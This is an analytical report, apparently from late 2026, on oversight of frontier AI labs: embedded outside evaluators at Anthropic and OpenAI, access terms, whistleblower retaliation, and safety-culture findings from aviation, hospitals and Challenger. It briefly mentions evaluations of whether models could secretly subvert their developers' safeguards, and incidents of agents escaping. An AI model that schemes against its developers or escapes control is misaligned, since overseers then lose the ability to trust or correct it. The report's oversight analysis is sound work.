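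Even with better laws, retaliation would still be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the January dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone who remains at the company learns from this. SB 53's rule on proof makes a case easier to win, but few people would choose years of litigation over keeping quiet.

### Anthropic lets METR in

The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or severely restrict its work with METR. On 12 September Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic announced its terms first.

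On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

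These terms give an Anthropic employee much of the clarity that the dismissed researchers wanted. She knows that she can talk to METR about a failed test or a manager's decision but can't describe a model's architecture. This exclusion means that if Anthropic adopted a design that made its models harder to monitor, METR could not examine the design, though it might see that the models' written reasoning had become less informative.

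Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs had a more basic objection. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with documents, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of experience. His firm is in the security business, but Anthropic's size supports his point, since it has thousands of employees.

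### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked them to its promises under the White House accord. METR's inclusion means that the dismissals did not end OpenAI's work with it, but the work is narrow:

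- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
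- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will publish some of them.

Apollo's terms allow the closest comparison with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
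| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert safeguards |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Information withheld | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property |
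| Publication | No veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The publication terms are fairly similar, but the rules on talking to staff differ. According to Apollo's public announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish anything based on a discussion with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But if an engineer told Apollo that her manager had ordered her to ignore an alert, and no document recorded the order, Apollo could not publish her claim unless OpenAI formally confirmed it.

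She might never get that far, because if she isn't on the approved list and contacts Apollo herself, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her. A frightened employee is unlikely to want OpenAI to know she has approached an investigator, especially a few weeks after it dismissed people over their contact with outsiders.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled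 that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised them.

Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments as useful work by credible groups, but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main question in the dispute over its conduct before the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but the power to approve team members could easily matter. METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of leaking.

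OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

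The lack of a standard is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but a weaker reason to limit conversations, because Anthropic had announced a month earlier that its staff could talk to METR much more freely. Anthropic had also once given Greenblatt employee-level access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). OpenAI may have been especially cautious after a leak. By the end of November, it had given outsiders more access than before, but not the access Altman had promised.

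OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a second assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would then see how test results affect decisions to release a model, which could show whether a bad result from someone like the engineer with the three-day test ever delays a launch.

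## What other high-risk industries show about culture, turnover and safety rules

For decades, researchers in steel mills, hospitals, chemical plants and airlines have measured how workplace culture relates to safety. They found a fairly strong link between culture and how well staff keep safety rules, and a weaker one between culture and accidents. Their evidence on turnover and competition is patchier. Nobody has published figures connecting an AI lab's culture with how well its staff keep safety rules.

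### Safety climate, rule-keeping and accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. Safety climate, the survey measure of safety culture, correlated at 0.48 with compliance, the safe behaviour an employer requires.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things are unrelated. To picture 0.48, divide workers into the half who rate their climate higher and the half who rate it lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 66% of the first half will keep the rules better than the median worker, compared with 34% of the second. The same conversion for other results in the meta-analysis gives:

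| Link | Correlation | Evidence | Better half that also beats the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's view of the climate and rule-keeping | 0.48 | 18 samples, 6,783 people | 66% |
| One person's view of the climate and accidents | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people | 54% |
| A group's shared climate and its accidents | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups | 63% |
| Job attitudes and rule-keeping | 0.30 | 3 samples, 624 people | 60% |
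| A group's work pressure and its rule-keeping | −0.38 | 3 samples, 182 groups | 62% |
| Rule-keeping and accidents | −0.14 | 8 samples, 1,905 people | 54% |

The percentages for accidents are rough, because most people have no accidents. The correlations are somewhat higher than in the original studies, because Christian and colleagues adjusted them for unreliable questionnaires. The unadjusted figure for climate and rule-keeping was 0.36.

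The main weakness is that 92% of the safety measures for individuals came from the workers themselves. Workers who want to appear careful may give flattering answers about both their employer and their own conduct. This doesn't seem to have inflated the accident figures, since climate had a slightly stronger link with official records (−0.20) than with worker-reported accidents (−0.13). But only one of the 31 individual-level samples on safe behaviour used records or outside observers, so the 0.48 figure is less reliable than its sample size suggests.

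"Job attitudes" combines satisfaction with commitment to the organisation, so it is this research's closest measure of staff loyalty. Staff with better job attitudes followed the rules somewhat more, but climate was more strongly linked to following them. What an employer rewards seems to matter more than how much staff like the employer, though the evidence comes from only three samples.

Groups under more work pressure followed the safety rules less well and had more accidents, which is relevant to a lab rushing to release a model. However, the measure is slightly circular because some questionnaires counted pressure to take shortcuts as part of work pressure.

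Following safety rules was only weakly linked to accidents. Accidents depend partly on luck, and some rules probably address the wrong dangers. A lab could therefore have a good culture and staff who follow the rules, and still release a dangerous model because it tested for the wrong dangers.

*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 people to find which working conditions best explained burnout, engagement and safety. A supportive environment was the most consistent benefit in every industry. Burnt-out employees worked less safely and engaged ones more safely. These are associations, but they give reason to doubt that a lab can keep its staff exhausted for months without affecting their testing.

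### Accidents also change the survey answers

*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) reports that several meta-analyses have shown safety climate to be a robust predictor of safety outcomes. "Predictor" can be misleading here, because many studies measured the climate after the accidents had happened. An employee who has just seen a colleague break an arm may decide that managers don't care about safety. Her survey answer is then a result of the accident and is weak evidence about what caused it.

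Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies by whether the injuries came before or after safety climate was measured. The correlation between past injuries and a group's later climate was −0.29 (ten samples, 251 groups), and the correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.24 (11 samples, about 450 groups). The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so it isn't clear which link is stronger. Both links probably exist, and a bad accident record could lower morale and make further accidents more likely.

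Beus and colleagues found 32 samples linking past injuries to a person's view of the climate, but only one study that measured the climate first. The −0.14 in the table is therefore very little evidence on whether an individual's view of the climate helps prevent accidents. The group results are more useful. Beus et al. (2019) also found that the link with past incidents was nearly twice as strong for work groups as for individuals, though the difference was not statistically significant.

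Safety climate surveys also become less predictive over time. In the studies that measured climate first, the link between climate and injuries weakened as the period for counting injuries grew longer. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) points out that climate itself changes. An old survey may therefore no longer describe the organisation accurately.

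Accident counts can also be unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit which suggested that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing bonuses. A workplace where people are afraid to report can therefore look safer than one where they report honestly. The same could happen at an AI lab that punished teams every time an agent escaped.

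This research would affect how to interpret a survey of OpenAI's staff taken now, in late 2026. If they gave the company low marks for safety, they might be describing a culture that led to the attack on Hugging Face, or reacting to the attack itself. A survey from June would be far more informative, if the company has one.

### What turnover costs

Meta-analyses give different estimates of how much turnover harms an organisation. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined 110 independent samples and found a correlation of −0.15 between total turnover and performance. The correlation was the same for resignations, −0.17 for layoffs, and almost zero for dismissals of individuals. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) found an average correlation of only −0.03 across 48 samples,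 although it was considerably stronger under some conditions.

Even −0.15 is modest. By the same conversion as before, 55% of the organisations with lower turnover would perform better than the median. Some of that link may exist because people leave companies that are already failing. Most of these studies measured outcomes such as productivity, sales or profit, which a company can improve for a while by neglecting safety.

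Hospitals offer more direct evidence. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts in England* (Moscelli et al., 2024) followed 148 hospital trusts over nine years. When nurse turnover at a trust was one standard deviation higher, about 35 more patients died within 30 days for every 100,000 admitted. That increase is small for any one patient but serious for a health service. The study compared each trust with itself over time, but other problems at a trust may have raised both turnover and deaths.

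Some turnover can be safer than none, however. *Impact of Nursing Unit Turnover on Patient Outcomes in Hospitals* (Bae, Mark and Fried, 2010) covered 268 nursing units in 141 American hospitals. Patients fell less often in units with low turnover than in units with no turnover, but units with moderate turnover learned less as a group than units with none. A few newcomers may notice risks that everyone else has stopped seeing, but when more people leave, a unit loses staff who know how the work is done.

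None of these studies examines what happens when the most safety-minded people leave, which is the main worry about OpenAI in 2024. But the hospital results suggest that departures can harm safety even when the people leaving are fairly typical, because the remaining staff have to cover for them and train their replacements.

### Profits, rivals and safety

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether financial pressure makes airlines less safe. She used records of 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines, particularly the smaller ones, tended to have more accidents and incidents. An airline short of money can postpone maintenance or training, and passengers are unlikely to notice. But poor management might cause both the losses and the accidents.

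A later study, *Perils and Profits* (Madsen, 2013), found instead that accidents and incidents at American airlines between 1990 and 2007 were most likely when a company was close to its profit target. Managers just short of a target, or just above it, may be especially tempted to save a little on safety. If so, the danger for AI labs would be greatest when two of them are nearly level, and a lab that was hopelessly behind might have less reason to cut a safety test.

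Profit is only an indirect measure of competition. American airlines began competing much harder after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, yet their fatal accident rate kept falling. Better aircraft and navigation were making flying safer at the same time, and the government continued to regulate safety. The accident rate might have fallen faster without the added competition, but any harm from competition was too small to cancel out these other improvements.

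The study closest to the labs' situation is *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), which analysed 28 million car emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, and garages that failed a car were more likely to lose the customer. Testers faced pressure from customers who wanted a pass, much as an engineer does when their company wants to launch. The comparison isn't exact, because leniency directly wins a garage customers but only gains a lab time.

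### Challenger and the acceptance of small deviations

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain how a careful organisation becomes less careful, which statistics of this kind do not show. Her book is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

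Engineers first found damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but they investigated, concluded there was a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When more flights came back with damaged seals, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that most of the people involved were following NASA's procedures conscientiously, and that the procedures helped each exception become the new standard.

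On the evening before the launch, engineers at the contractor that made the boosters advised against launching in the forecast cold. Their data were incomplete, and after NASA managers challenged them, the contractor's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers were in effect having to prove that the launch was dangerous, when NASA would normally have expected them to prove it was safe. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have made a similar assumption in June 2026, when they advised that a hacking test could continue.

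A two-week safety test could shrink in the same way. If a team cuts it by 15% before each launch, the first cut removes about two days and later cuts remove less. After nine launches, the test lasts just over three days. No single decision is dramatic, and each manager can point out that the previous, slightly longer test caused no trouble. A lab could guard against this by comparing each test with the original standard instead of with the last launch's test.

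*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Challenger as an example of an organisation failing to combine what its separate teams knew. OpenAI had the same problem in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

Vaughan bases her explanation on a single case, which she chose because it ended in disaster. Organisations routinely accept small deviations, often correctly, and the harmless ones don't prompt inquiries. Her book can therefore explain how deviations become normal, but not how often this leads to an accident.

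### Boeing and the fear of reporting

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had already worked well on a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots. AI labs face a similar temptation to rely on earlier tests when a new model resembles one they have already tested.

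In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of safety management at Boeing and other aircraft makers. The panel on Boeing reported in February 2024, after reading thousands of pages of company documents and conducting more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Many employees did not know about the company's programme to improve that culture.

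Employees also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. They had some reason to, because the manager who decided someone's pay and promotion could also investigate that person's safety report. Many staff still preferred telling their own manager about concerns to using Boeing's official channel, which works well if the manager is good but badly if the manager is responsible for the problem.

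The panel did not compare Boeing with a safer manufacturer or measure how many concerns went unreported. Its evidence is still better than anything available on the AI labs, because it had a mandate from Congress and could question hundreds of employees. OpenAI, by contrast, restricts its outside assessors' contact with staff.

### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Some researchers have interviewed people in the AI industry whose safety-related work is usually called "responsible AI". That work mostly covers fairness, bias and ethics, so it overlaps only partly with research on catastrophic risk. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had persuaded those companies to take responsible AI more seriously.

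Every participant mentioned fear of bad publicity. One said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". Participants also often cited regulation, and some companies worried that even a weak lawsuit would bring embarrassing documents to light. But fear of bad publicity also led one company to avoid discussing its responsible-AI work or making it visible, in case journalists found fault with it.

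Few of the companies opposed the work in principle, but they tended to put other goals first when the two competed. Many participants said that the arrival of generative AI had made people more aware of possible harms, but it had often made companies even more eager to build products.

Wang and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, who found three obstacles for ethics staff at technology companies. Product launches took priority over their work, ethics was hard to express in numbers, and frequent reorganisations scattered the people who knew what had been tried before. The last obstacle suggests that a lab may lose much of what a safety team knew how to do if it breaks up the team and moves its members to other jobs. Retention figures can miss this loss because nobody has left the company.

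Wang and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks, social media and referrals, and asked mainly about successes. They do not identify any of the companies as a frontier lab. With 16 interviews, they can show that these pressures exist but not how common they are.

### What carries over to frontier labs

Frontier labs differ from steel mills and hospitals in ways that should affect how far these findings apply, most obviously in who is harmed and when. Most studies of safety climate count injuries to workers, so the people surveyed have a personal interest in safe conduct. A careless test at an AI lab is more likely to harm strangers, perhaps months later. Hospital deaths, fires and chemical releases are closer parallels. I expect the link between safety climate and accidents to be weaker at a lab, or at least much harder to detect.

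Labs also have few settled procedures, so findings about compliance are of limited use there. In the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, though, climate had a slightly stronger correlation (0.59) with voluntary safety behaviour, which includes speaking up and whistleblowing. Much of what matters at a lab is voluntary, such as investigating an odd result that no rule covers, so a good climate might be even more valuable there.

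But safety climate appears to work partly by improving what people know about safety, and knowledge of safe practice had one of the strongest links with safe behaviour in the same analysis. An experienced pipefitter knows which joints are dangerous, whereas nobody yet knows which tests would reliably reveal that a model is deceiving its developers. Motivated staff at AI labs may therefore work hard on the wrong tests.

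Culture survey results go out of date faster when a lab grows quickly. If a lab's research staff grows by 152% in a year, which is Zeki's estimate for Anthropic, the people who answered last year's survey can make up no more than 40% of this year's team. The newcomers may share the habits of earlier staff, but the lab would have to survey them to find out.

The effect of good outside job offers is less clear. Many of the workers in these studies could not easily have found another job at the same pay, and may have stayed quiet for that reason. A sought-after AI researcher can object with less fear of unemployment, but she can also leave instead. Research on factories and hospitals can't show which effect is larger.

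Weak regulation probably makes competition more dangerous at AI labs than in aviation. Rose found her link between profits and accidents in an industry whose regulator could ground an airline. California can fine a lab that violates its own safety framework, but labs don't need certification from any American agency before releasing a model. The interviews by Wang and colleagues also suggest that outside pressure is one of the main reasons responsible-AI work is taken seriously, so a good culture may be a poor substitute for regulation.

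Kroll and colleagues are the most confident that lessons from older industries apply to AI. They see in the technology sector many of the conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including permanent rush and cultures of "no bad news". They recommend senior safety roles, rewards for people who look for faults, and honest reviews after near misses. But they warn against "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and argue that organisations can improve safety but the work is never finished. A lab that ran a culture course, bought a reporting tool and considered the matter settled would be making that mistake. Boeing also had a safety culture programme, but many of its employees had not heard of it.

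They draw their lessons from known disasters and don't test whether companies that avoided disasters lacked the same conditions. They also reject the idea that AI itself could cause a catastrophe, though many safety researchers at the labs believe it could. Their advice about organisations doesn't depend on that view, because a lab that worries about losing control of its models also needs people to report bad news.

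A study of AI labs could use the design of *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010), which surveyed a large number of chemical processing workers and matched the results with incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. If the true correlation between safety climate and incidents at AI labs were −0.24, as in the studies that measured climate before injuries, researchers would need about 130 teams for an 80% chance of detecting it. One lab might not have that many comparable teams, so several would have to share their survey results and use the same definition of an incident.
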